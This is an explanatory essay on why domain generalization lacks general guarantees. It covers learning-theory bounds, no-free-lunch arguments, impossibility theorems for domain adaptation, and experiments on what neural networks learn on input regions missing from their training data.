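# Why Domain Generalization Has No General Guarantees: Models on Inputs Unlike Their Training Data

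## What domain generalization asks of a model, and what would count as a guarantee

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source that contributed no training data. Suppose a company trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three hospitals, then sells it to a fourth, whose patients and scanners were not represented in the training data. The classifier may do worse there. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from UC Berkeley, cites a 2018 finding by Zech and colleagues that networks trained on pneumonia X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the first. In an older and starker case from image recognition, Torralba and Efros's person classifier scored 99.6% on images from its own dataset and 11.8% on images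 from another, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) recount in *Domain Generalization*.

### The terms, on the hospital example

Each hospital is a domain. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. Here the input is a scan and the label is "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", so the distribution describes how often each kind of scan occurs and how often that kind of scan comes from a patient with pneumonia. The three hospitals that supplied labelled scans are the source domains, and the fourth is the target domain.

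The support of a domain is the part of the input space where it can produce examples. The unseen region is the part of the input space outside the support of all the training data. If the three hospitals X-ray only adults, children's scans are in the unseen region, however much data those hospitals provide. An unusual adult scan that happens to be missing from the dataset is still inside the support, because more data from the same hospitals would eventually include one.

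A learning method picks its classifier from a hypothesis class, the set of input-to-label functions it can choose from. In a very small class, for example, each classifier might reduce a scan to two numbers, such as the brightness of each lung, plot them as a point, and label everything on one side of a straight line "pneumonia". The usual measure of how rich a class is, its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points that are not in a row, but never for four. If the points are the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 3, far smaller than that of large neural networks.

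The default way to choose a function within the class is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the scans from all three hospitals, ignores which came from where, and takes the function with the lowest average error. Often many functions do equally well, and inductive bias is whatever makes the method choose one of them over the others. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual sources of this bias in modern systems, among them the optimiser, the architecture and the order of the training data. It also explains that training data fix behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions match the data there but differ elsewhere. When the fourth hospital feeds in a child's scan, the output therefore depends on the inductive bias.

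If the fourth hospital provides some of its own scans for training, labelled or not, the problem becomes the easier one of domain adaptation. In domain generalization, the developers have no data from the target during training. The field began in 2011 with *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, in which Blanchard, Lee and Scott wanted to automate a tedious job in blood diagnostics, sorting a patient's cells into lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) and others. Each patient was a domain. Their predictor needed no retraining for a new patient, but it did take that patient's whole batch of unlabelled cells as an extra input, so the boundary between the two problems was a little blurred at the start. With 10 patients for training and 25 for testing, it misclassified 2.29% of cells, against 2.32% for a single classifier trained on the pooled data.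 Later work also reported tiny gains over ordinary training. Muandet and colleagues gave the problem its present name two years after the 2011 paper.

### Why the ordinary guarantee works, and where it stops

Learning theory offers a guarantee when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose a single classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the data, then tested on 10,000 scans drawn independently from one distribution D. Changing one scan changes the observed error rate by at most one ten-thousandth, so the observed rate is rarely far from the true one. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives McDiarmid's inequality as the probabilistic foundation of the guarantee. In this example, the inequality puts the chance of a gap of two percentage points or more below one in a thousand.

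Training complicates this, because the method chooses its classifier after looking at the scans and may choose one that merely got lucky on them. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every function in the class at once, and for that the class must not be too rich. Ten thousand points have 2^10,000 possible labellings, of which straight lines can produce at most about 1.7 × 10^11. That is a lot of chances to get lucky, but the probability of a lucky result falls exponentially with the number of scans, and with enough scans it wins. For a class of VC dimension d and n training scans, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ every function h in the class satisfies

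$$\mathrm{err}_D(h)\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(h)\;+\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The error on new scans is at most the error on the training scans plus a margin, which grows with the richness of the class and shrinks with the amount of data. The constant C does not depend on D. Wang, Bai and colleagues follow the same logic but measure richness by Rademacher complexity (how well the class can fit random labels) and split the margin into a complexity term and a confidence term.

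The bound limits only the gap between two error rates. If no straight line separates the sick from the healthy, both rates are high and the bound still holds. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes this point about small hypothesis classes, where theory can rule out overfitting but not underfitting.

The first step fails at the fourth hospital. The training error is a good estimate of err_D(h) because the scans came from D, the mixture of the three source hospitals. At a hospital with distribution T, we need to know err_T(h), and the training scans are not a sample from T. Another million scans from the source hospitals would shrink the margin of error for err_D(h) to almost nothing, but would not change the difference between err_D(h) and err_T(h).

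*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) presents a bound from Ben-David and colleagues that caps the target error at the source error plus two terms. The first is twice the total variation distance between the two input distributions. That distance is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one set of scans. The second term is the average disagreement between the two labelling rules, which nobody can measure without labels from the target. Suppose 30% of the fourth hospital's scans show children and none of the training scans do. The distance is then at least 0.3, so the bound is at least 60%, which is higher than the error rate from tossing a coin. Other versions of the bound use less strict distances, but they also require some information about how the two domains relate.

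### Three ways the fourth hospital can differ

Sometimes only the mix of patients changes. The fourth hospital might see more elderly people, while the same image still means the same thing everywhere. This is covariate shift inside the support. If no kind of scan is more than five times as common at the fourth hospital as in the training mixture, the error there is at most five times the source error, so 2% becomes 10% at worst. A limited hypothesis class still causes trouble. When the true boundary between sick and healthy is curved, the best straight line is the one that fits where the source scans are dense, and Muandet and colleagues point out that such an approximate solution is sensitive to changes in the inputs.

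A changed rule is worse. Radiologists at the fourth hospital may count milder cases as pneumonia. Or the source hospitals may have used portable scanners mainly for their sickest patients, so that the look of a portable scan predicted the disease, while the fourth hospital uses them for everyone. The look of the scan is then a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the source domains but not in the target. Blanchard, Lee and Scott allowed the rule to change from patient to patient, but their application was special because an expert could work out the right labels for a new patient from the overall pattern of the unlabelled cells. Where the inputs carry no such clue, nobody can detect a changed rule without labels from the target domain.

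For children, the unseen region, the calculation with the factor of five breaks down, because a kind of scan that never occurs in the sources is infinitely more common at the target. Assuming that the rule stays the same does not help much, since two rules can agree on every adult and disagree on every child, and data from three adult hospitals cannot distinguish them. Assuming that the true rule is smooth or simple is not enough either. The reason given in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) is that regularity is local and extrapolation is global. Smoothness ties the label of a scan to those of its near neighbours, which is enough to fill gaps between training examples, but two equally smooth functions can match closely on the observed range and diverge outside it.

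A real hospital will usually differ in all of these ways at once, and nobody will know the proportions.

### What people mean by a guarantee

Here, a guarantee means a proven bound on error, together with the assumptions under which it holds. Some guarantees are much stronger than others.

A buyer would most like a guarantee that covers every possible domain, such as an error below 5% at any hospital. No method can give one, and a truth table with a few missing rows is enough to prove this. Choosing a smaller hypothesis class does not make such a guarantee possible either. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, consider exact recovery of a rule on an infinite set of inputs. They prove that for any class of more than two functions and any training size, the inputs can be divided into observed and unobserved ones so that every learner fails on at least one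 possible target. They conclude that a guarantee can only hold for a hypothesis class together with the structure that links what the learner observes to what it does not. Positive results are possible when the allowed domains are restricted. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) contains negative results for unrestricted domains and a positive one for domains whose inputs, given the label, follow Gaussian distributions of related form, a condition that real X-rays may not meet.

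A weaker guarantee covers most, but not all, of the domains drawn from some process. It assumes that the three hospitals and the fourth are drawn independently from one distribution over hospitals, often called a meta-distribution. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) look for a classifier whose error stays below a threshold τ on all but a small fraction γ of the hospitals in that distribution. Earlier work mostly bounded the average error across domains. The paper uses a small example to show that this can mislead, because a classifier with an average error of 25% could be right for every patient at three quarters of the hospitals and wrong for every patient at the rest.

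This kind of guarantee treats the hospitals themselves as the sample, and three is a very small sample. The bound on average error in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) includes a confidence term that depends only on the number of domains, which here are hospitals. With three hospitals and 95% confidence, that term is 0.71 on a scale where 1 means always wrong. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 600 hospitals. If the fourth hospital is a children's clinic that the process would never have produced, the guarantee does not apply to it.

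Other guarantees are relative to a benchmark. Dwork and colleagues compare their classifier with the single function in the hypothesis class that has the lowest error on its worst domain. They assume that this error is reasonably low, 30% in their illustration, but nothing else about how the domains relate. If even the best function does no better than chance at some hospital, a proof that the classifier comes close to it gives patients there no useful guarantee.

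The last kind of guarantee is that the classifier is either right or abstains, which in a hospital would mean passing the scan to a radiologist. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* takes this approach to "silent failures". The classifier accepts an input from a new domain when a score predicts that its answer will be trustworthy and rejects it otherwise, so accuracy on the accepted inputs can be raised by rejecting more. Because a classifier that abstains on everything would meet this guarantee, a useful version has to limit both the errors among the answers given and the share of cases refused.

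### Two claims about life without a general guarantee

People use models on new domains, often with success, despite the lack of a general guarantee. The first claim to test is that domain generalization works in practice without a theory that explains it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab observe that deep networks trained with plain empirical risk minimization can generalize under distribution shift and outperform algorithms designed for the purpose. They found that the theory of Ben-David and colleagues gives no tight explanation for this. Scores on the standard benchmarks have since risen a good deal, but *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* leaves open whether the methods improved or the models started from better pretraining. If the gains come from pretraining, they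 may not be evidence of domain generalization, because a model pretrained on a large share of the web's images may have already encountered the "unseen" domain.

The second claim is that calibrated uncertainty partly makes up for the missing guarantee. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Plaut argues for this approach with the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered table and now finds a vase in the way. The training data is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, and better training methods won't settle which is true. The robot should notice that it is uncertain and ask. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* also lists among its research priorities a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to build AI systems that explicitly track their uncertainty.

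But calibration also describes frequencies under a particular distribution. If a model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident at the three source hospitals, we still have to test whether the same holds at the fourth. Plaut's own early evidence is mixed. In a video game where the coin had always been at the far right during training, an agent kept running to the right wall after the experimenters moved the coin. Plaut and collaborators let the agent ask for help. A simple threshold on the agent's own confidence was one of the two best triggers for asking, while several more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar input did no better than asking at random.

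## A truth table with missing rows: the proof that data alone guarantee nothing

A small table can illustrate the problem with the children's scans. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. The training data cover six kinds, none of them tasty, and leave out the two that are both hot and bright. A classifier would face this gap if it trained in a kitchen that never serves hot, bright oatmeal and then moved to one that does.

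If the three features settle the matter completely, exactly four rules agree with the data:

| Hot | Bright | Reeking | Tasty, in the data | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
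| yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | missing | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | missing | no | yes | no | yes |

Rule 1 is "never tasty" and rule 4 is "tasty when hot and bright". Rules 2 and 3 add a condition about the smell.

A learner that answers "no" for both missing bowls makes no mistakes under rule 1, one mistake under rule 2 or 3, and two under rule 4. Averaged over the four rules, its error rate on the missing rows is (0 + ½ + ½ + 1)/4, or 50%. Any other pair of answers gives the same four error rates in a different order, so the average is always 50%, and one rule always makes both answers wrong. A learner that tosses a coin for each bowl has an expected error of 50% under every rule. No other way of randomizing can bring the worst case below 50%, because the average over the four rules is still 50% and the worst rule is at least as bad as the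 average.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the learner produces its answers or how many bowls from the first kitchen it was trained on.

### From two rows to a whole region

With k missing rows, there are 2^k ways to complete the table, and exactly one of them contradicts the learner on every missing row. The learner's average error over all completions is still 50%, because each missing row's label is "yes" in half of them and "no" in the other half. With 20 missing rows, there are about a million completions, and a learner gets 15 or more of those rows right in about 2% of them. The same holds for the best neural network and for a program that always answers "no", although they succeed on different completions. *Statistical Learning Theory*, a 2008 overview of the field, makes the broader point that for essentially any error rate, some labelling of the unseen points produces it.

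Suppose the target domain puts probability p on the missing rows. For any deterministic learner, some completion gives a target error of at least p, and the average over completions is at least p/2. If 30% of the fourth hospital's scans show children, these lower bounds are 30% and 15%, plus any error from mistakes on adults. If the classifier misclassifies 2% of the adults, its total error cannot exceed 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 31.4%. This limit is much tighter than the total-variation bound of 60%, but it requires knowing the error on the new hospital's adults and the share of children. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a bound that also measures how far the supports of two domains fail to overlap.

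### Wolpert's theorem

The oatmeal table is a small case of the best-known "no free lunch" theorem. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) studied error on inputs absent from the training data, which he called off-training-set error. Loosely put, he proved that for any two algorithms A and B, A does better than B under as many possible rules as B does better than A. This holds even when A is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, and B is "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that does worst.

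Wolpert's theorem is compatible with the ordinary guarantee. Thirty yes-or-no features make a table of more than a billion rows, so a training set of a million leaves over 99.9% of them blank, yet classifiers often do well on new examples from the same source. The theorem allows this because it averages over every possible table, and nearly all tables look like coin tosses. A small hypothesis class would almost never fit training data from such a table. The ordinary guarantee would still hold, but with an error of about 50% on both the training data and new data. When a small class does fit ten thousand scans, the fit is strong evidence that the table isn't random, though only for the kinds of scan that the source hospitals produce.

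Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most of learning theory measures error over all inputs, seen and unseen, and they do not accept that Wolpert's measure is clearly better. The choice of measure makes no difference in the unseen region, because every input there is outside the training set.

The theorem also depends on scoring each answer as right or wrong. Wolpert notes that with squared error, some algorithms do have an advantage, even without any assumption about the missing rows. Suppose the learner states a probability that a missing bowl is tasty. If it states 0 or 1, its squared error is either 0 or 1 and averages 0.5 over the completions, while a stated probability of one half always gives an error of 0.25. The learner still can't improve its answers without an assumption about the missing rows, but it can avoid the extra error from false confidence.

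### What covariate shift guarantees inside the support

The earlier calculation with a factor of five is one case of a general bound, which has a short proof. Under covariate shift, a classifier h has the same chance e(x) of being wrong on an input x wherever that input turns up. Suppose also that the target distribution T never gives any input more than B times the probability that the source distribution D gives it. Then

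$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)=\sum_x T(x)\,e(x)\;\le\;\sum_x B\,D(x)\,e(x)=B\,\mathrm{err}_D(h)$$

With a source error of 1% and B = 10, the target error is at most 10%. It reaches 10% when all the mistakes fall on inputs that make up 1% of the source and 10% of the target. The same argument holds for continuous inputs, with densities in place of probabilities.

Suppose children make up one in a thousand of the source scans and 30% of the target scans. B is then at least 300. A classifier that gets every child's scan wrong and every adult's scan right has a source error of only 0.1%, but a target error of 30%. If children make up one in a million of the source scans, B rises to at least 300,000 and the source error falls to 0.0001%, while the target error stays at 30%. If the source contains no children, their scans are outside its support, and B is infinite because the ratio's denominator is zero.

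Methods built on this ratio need the same condition. Importance weighting gives each training example a weight of T(x)/D(x) so that the source sample resembles the target, but there is nothing to reweight where the source has no examples. A proof in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) still assumes that the target gives no probability to anything the source cannot produce.

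Even a modest B helps little when every function in the hypothesis class makes a fair number of mistakes, as straight lines do when the true boundary is curved. *Domain adaptation* (2012) includes a proof that any learner needs data from the target distribution when the classifier must come from a predefined class.

### Seeing the target's inputs is not enough

One might hope to do better with a look at the new domain. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, gave the learner labelled examples from the source and unlabelled ones from the target. This is more than domain generalization allows, so whatever is impossible here is impossible there too. They examined three assumptions:

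- the two input distributions are close to each other;
- some function in the hypothesis class has low error on both domains;
- the labelling rule is the same in both (covariate shift).

Earlier work had shown that two conditions are sufficient together: the training and test distributions are close, and a single function performs well on both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

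The paper's main example uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and are all labeled 0, and the even-numbered points form the target and are all labeled 1. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point occurs in both domains. The hypothesis class contains the threshold functions, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The paper measures how close the domains are only on sets where two functions in the class disagree. For thresholds, those sets are intervals, and any interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and even points, so the two domains count as very close. Yet the threshold that fits the source perfectly outputs 0 nearly everywhere and is wrong on nearly all of the target.

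The proof uses only two of the possible completions, one that labels every even point 1 and one that labels every even point 0. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and its two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. So for every learner and every sample size, one of the completions produces a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. This result is more worrying than the oatmeal table because the learner fails even when it only has to choose between two very regular rules.

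A similar construction works when a good shared function exists but the distributions are far apart. The source puts only a small share of its probability on a short interval, while the target puts all of its probability there. Inside the interval, source and target points again alternate. Whichever labels the target has, some threshold does well on both domains, but the learner can't tell which one.

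Reweighting can increase the error. Another pair of examples from the paper shares the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data, but the target's true labels differ. If they follow the source's rule, reweighting brings the error down towards zero, while ordinary training is wrong on the whole target. If they are the opposite, which violates the covariate shift assumption, reweighting is wrong on the whole target and ordinary training makes no errors there. The learner can't determine from the data which case it is in.

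These theorems do not contradict the bound with B, because B is infinite in the odd-and-even example. But Ben-David and colleagues add that the problem would remain if every missing point had some very small probability. B would then be finite but enormous, and a sample of realistic size would still contain hardly any of those points. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions the required number of examples grows without limit as the input space grows. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be cheaper, unlabelled ones from the target.

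### No learned representation is safe everywhere

Many methods for domain generalization first learn a representation, which maps each input to a summary meant to keep what matters and drop what is peculiar to a domain, and then train a predictor on the summaries. In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) compared such representations with a deliberately useless one that gives every input the same summary. A predictor trained on these identical summaries can only give one answer, the most common label in the source. They assumed that the learner knows the source distribution exactly, so that small samples would not affect the comparison.

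They prove that for every target domain outside the source's support on which the learned representation beats the constant one, there are many on which it does strictly worse. The proof is short. If the learned representation ever helps, it must lead to an answer other than the default on at least one unseen input. We can then build a domain that puts 90% of its probability on that input, with the default answer correct there, and makes the remaining 10% look like the source. On this domain, the constant predictor is wrong at most 10% of the time and the learned one at least 90%, assuming the mapping involves no randomness. Covariate shift does not rule this domain out, because the input is outside the source's support.

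A real hospital is unlikely to send the same X-ray nine times out of ten, and the theorem doesn't estimate how common bad domains are. It does rule out a representation that is at least as good as the constant one on every possible target. Ruan and colleagues also prove a guarantee that requires knowledge of the targets. If the representation keeps all the information relevant to the label, and the summaries from every domain cover the same range, a predictor trained on one domain does as well as possible on all of them. They suggest that captions can supply some of this knowledge, because a photograph and a sketch of the same thing often have similar descriptions.

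### The objection that the world is not random

Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every possible table, but nobody believes the world works this way. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) develop this objection in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings can be compressed by 20 bits or more, but the labels in real datasets compress well. The paper shows this by using trained networks as compressors, and its results rule out uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence for the image datasets it tested.

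Goldblum and colleagues also present evidence that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate, and even untrained language models with random weights gave higher probability to simple sequences. Image-recognition networks learned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, that the researchers had rearranged into meaningless pictures. If the world tends to follow simple rules and networks are biased towards them, there is no reason to expect 50% error on new examples.

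This is a good answer to the claim about averages, as the oatmeal table shows. Suppose that simpler rules are more likely, with probability ½ for "never tasty", ¼ for "tasty when hot and bright", and ⅛ for each of the others. Answering "no" twice then has an expected error of 37.5%, compared with 62.5% for answering "yes" twice, so the algorithms are no longer equal. But rule 4 is still possible, and under it the learner that answers "no" twice is wrong about both bowls.

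Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a tool and never advocated it. How well an algorithm does depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets, and showing that the real distribution is not uniform does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. In his view, arguments from short programs assume a distribution that favours short programs, which is consistent with his theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert has the burden of proof backwards, since he gives no good reason for starting from a uniform distribution, or from any distribution over problems. They keep a weaker theorem that needs no such distribution: every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. They add that this does not count against empirical risk minimization,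 which takes a hypothesis class as an input alongside the data and whose guarantees are relative to that class.

So the disagreement is mostly about averages and does not affect the worst-case argument. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between the existence of problems on which a learner fails and its failure on out-of-distribution test samples. Their guarantee covers new examples from the training distribution, but not examples from a domain with other inputs. For a classifier that a 1,000-bit program can describe, trained on 100,000 examples, it puts the error on new in-distribution examples within about six percentage points of the training error, with 95% confidence.

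Preferring simple rules doesn't close that gap, because the rules that cause trouble are often simple too. "Label the odd points 0 and the even points 1" is a very short program, and a hospital might use one short criterion for adults and another for children. A preference for short programs does select one completion over another, but the ranking of two short rules can depend on the programming language used to measure their length. Inside the support, enough data will outweigh a poor initial preference. But "never tasty" and "tasty when hot and bright" predict every bowl from the first kitchen equally well, so more of those bowls can't change the rules' relative probability. We would need experiments to find out which of the two a trained network would favour.

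## Logic functions with a missing region: what trained networks do there

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024), which extends a 2023 conference paper, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues test experimentally which of the functions that fit the training data a network learns. They use functions of yes-or-no inputs and remove one region of the inputs from training. They train a network on the rest until it makes almost no errors there, then examine its outputs in the removed region. They call this setting "generalization on the unseen".

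The setting isolates inductive bias because the network was trained on every input outside the missing region, or a large sample when there are too many to list, and can fit them all. The counting proof still rules out a network that does well on every possible completion of the function. But if networks of a given type always learn the same sort of completion, we could at least predict when they will fail.

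### A vote with two missing rows

Suppose three people vote, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and a network has to learn the majority decision. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote no. This removes two of the eight possible combinations, and the majority decision in both is no.

We can write any function of such inputs as a sum of products of the inputs. For the majority vote it is

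$$\mathrm{Maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$$

In every training example, at least one of the first two voters votes yes, so the product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero. We can therefore multiply it by any function Δ and add the result to the majority vote without changing a single training answer:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{Maj}(x)+\Delta(x)\,(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$$

On the two missing combinations the product equals 4, so a suitable Δ can produce any output there. There is no particular reason for training to arrive at Δ = 0, which would give the true majority vote.

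Abbe and colleagues found that it is the Δ that removes the largest products. The majority formula has one term that multiplies all three votes, −½x₁x₂x₃. Choosing Δ = x₃/2 adds +½x₁x₂x₃, which cancels it, and leaves

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$$

The function has no term that multiplies more than two votes, and it agrees with the majority on all six training combinations. If voters 1 and 2 vote no and voter 3 votes yes, it gives ½(−1 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 1) = +1, although the majority voted no. If all three vote no, it gives ½(−1 − 1 − 2 − 1 − 1) = −3. The sign is right, but −3 is not a possible outcome of the vote.

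In a test with 40 inputs, 37 of them irrelevant, and 32,768 training examples, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) learned this function with only a small deviation. The learned function gives voter 3 a special role. None of the four types of network tested recovered the true majority rule, which treats all three voters alike.

### Minimum-degree interpolators

The degree of a function is the number of inputs in its largest product, so the majority vote has degree 3 and the function above has degree 2. Abbe and colleagues use a finer measure, the degree profile, which lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. The profile is (¼, 0, ¾, 0) for the majority vote and (0, ½, 1½, 0) for the learned function. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller entry at the first position where they differ. An interpolator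 is a function that fits all the training answers. There is always exactly one interpolator with the lowest profile, called the minimum-degree interpolator.

For the oatmeal data, the lowest-degree function that fits is "never tasty". It is a constant, so its degree is 0, while "tasty when hot and bright" has degree 2 because it needs a product of two inputs.

The minimum-degree interpolator also ignores any input that never varied in training. Suppose the three hospitals' records had a yes-or-no entry for "adult", which was always yes. The interpolator would give a child the same answer as an adult with otherwise identical entries. That could be right or badly wrong, depending on the disease.

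The idea goes back to *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022), which studies this kind of frozen input. In one of its examples, the first of four inputs selects which two of the others to multiply, so the answer is x₂x₃ if x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ otherwise. If x₂ is always +1 in training, the lowest-degree fit replaces x₂x₃ with x₃, which is wrong on half of the missing inputs. The true rule arguably has the shorter description, since it always multiplies a pair, so a bias towards short descriptions might have worked better here.

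A minimum-degree fit can produce much larger errors. The parity function multiplies all its inputs together, so it gives +1 when the number of −1s is even. Suppose a network learns the parity of 15 inputs from examples with at most six −1s. Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one function of degree 6 or less fits these examples. Its mean squared error over all inputs, by their formula, is above nine million, although every right answer is +1 or −1. They offer this as an explanation of why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. When they trained an ordinary fully connected network on 15-input parity, the learned coefficient on the product of all 15 inputs shrank as the training examples were limited to fewer −1s.

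### Where there is a proof, and where there are only experiments

The most general proof is for random features models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and only the output weights are trained. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared output weights among all that fit the data. With d inputs, a product of k inputs appears in the random features with an average squared coefficient of roughly 1/dᵏ, so building that product from them takes squared output weights that sum to about dᵏ. The solution therefore avoids products of many inputs when the data can be fit without them.

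A parity of two inputs shows how strong this effect is. If the training data leave out (−1, −1), every fit that uses only these two inputs has the form

$$(1-\alpha)(x_1+x_2-1)+\alpha\,x_1x_2$$

The first part is the minimum-degree interpolator, the second is the true function, and α is the leakage. If we treat the penalties for degrees 0, 1 and 2 as exactly 1, d and d², the total penalty is (1 − α)²(1 + 2d) + α²d², which is lowest at α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)². This gives a leakage of 12% with 15 inputs and 0.2% with a thousand. The theorem covers the limit where the numbers of features and inputs both grow without bound while the number of relevant inputs stays fixed. It also requires the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit, to meet a condition. ReLU, the most common choice, meets it only in part, so a random features model with ReLU does not favour a product of three inputs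 over a product of four.

For linear networks, which only add up weighted inputs, the proofs cover a narrower case. One input is always +1 in training, so the network can fit the data either with a constant or by putting weight on that input. Abbe and colleagues prove that training makes the network rely almost entirely on the constant if the initial weights are small enough. They prove this for diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and for two-layer fully connected networks, under a condition on the initial weights. For deeper linear networks, they have a conjecture and a supporting experiment.

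Their evidence on transformers is experimental. They trained encoder-only transformers, in which every position can draw on every other, ten times on each of three functions of 15 inputs. The average coefficients were very close to those of the minimum-degree interpolator in all three cases. For the two-input parity, the interpolator gives −3 at the missing point, where the right answer is +1.

Changes in the set-up weaken the pattern. Ordinary fully connected networks learned a mixture of the two functions, and higher learning rates increased the leakage, although it stayed below one half in the test. Decoder-only models, such as those behind chatbots, use causal attention, in which each position draws only on earlier ones. When Abbe and colleagues imposed this restriction and removed the information about position, the leakage depended on where the relevant inputs were placed, and was negligible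 for most placements but 0.55 for one. When they restored the position information, the leakage was at most 0.17.

Two papers help explain the general tendency. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random weights are biased towards functions of low sensitivity, whose output rarely changes when one input bit flips. For long enough inputs, such a transformer always has some input where no single flip changes the output. Parity has no such input, because every flip changes its output. In the paper's experiments, the bias persisted after training. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) traces the difficulty of high-degree functions to the larger weights they require and the sharper curvature of the training error around those weights. Neither result is enough to predict the output on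 a particular missing region.

### A logical AND that breaks the pattern

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where the minimum-degree prediction fails. The function is the logical AND of 20 bits, which is 1 only if all the bits are 1. In training, the last five bits are always 1. Half of the examples are all ones, and the other half have a single 0 in the first 15 places. The test is the same except that the 0 falls among the last five.

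The minimum-degree interpolator ignores those last five bits and would answer 1 to every test example. It would be right only on the strings of all ones, which are half of the examples. The decoder-only transformer that Zhou and colleagues trained got every example right.

Zhou and colleagues propose that this happens because transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, and RASP-L is their restricted version, meant to contain only what a transformer can easily learn. It has no loops, and each line takes up at most one layer. In RASP-L, the AND of all the bits takes one line, which searches the input for a 0 and returns 1 if there is none. Searching only the first 15 places would make the program longer without improving the fit to the training data. They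 add that the result is specific to transformers and does not hold for ordinary fully connected networks.

The AND experiment is small, with only 16 different strings in its training distribution and five new ones in the test. Better support for the short-program account comes from problems longer than those in training. Models generalized to longer inputs on four tasks with short programs (counting, sorting, copying a string without repeated symbols and finding the most frequent symbol), but not on parity, addition or copying with repeats. Zhou and colleagues then rewrote parity so that it had a short program, by labelling the positions and having the model write out a running tally. After training on lengths up to 40, every run was perfect at length 50. This is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, because they used the theory to choose the change.

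Abbe and colleagues reply that the AND result is a boundary case, because all 20 bits matter to the answer. They tested this on a parity of four inputs, with one held fixed during training. With no other inputs, a transformer almost recovered the true function. When they added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the minimum-degree solution instead. This is good evidence that irrelevant inputs matter, though it comes from parity rather than AND. Zhou and colleagues see no inconsistency between the two sets of results, since neither group claims that its account applies everywhere.

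The short-program account is hard to apply in practice because, as its proponents acknowledge, finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably intractable. So in most cases nobody can work out the account's prediction in advance. Later work uses a more precisely defined language called C-RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes the account based on C-RASP as the most predictive one of length generalization so far.

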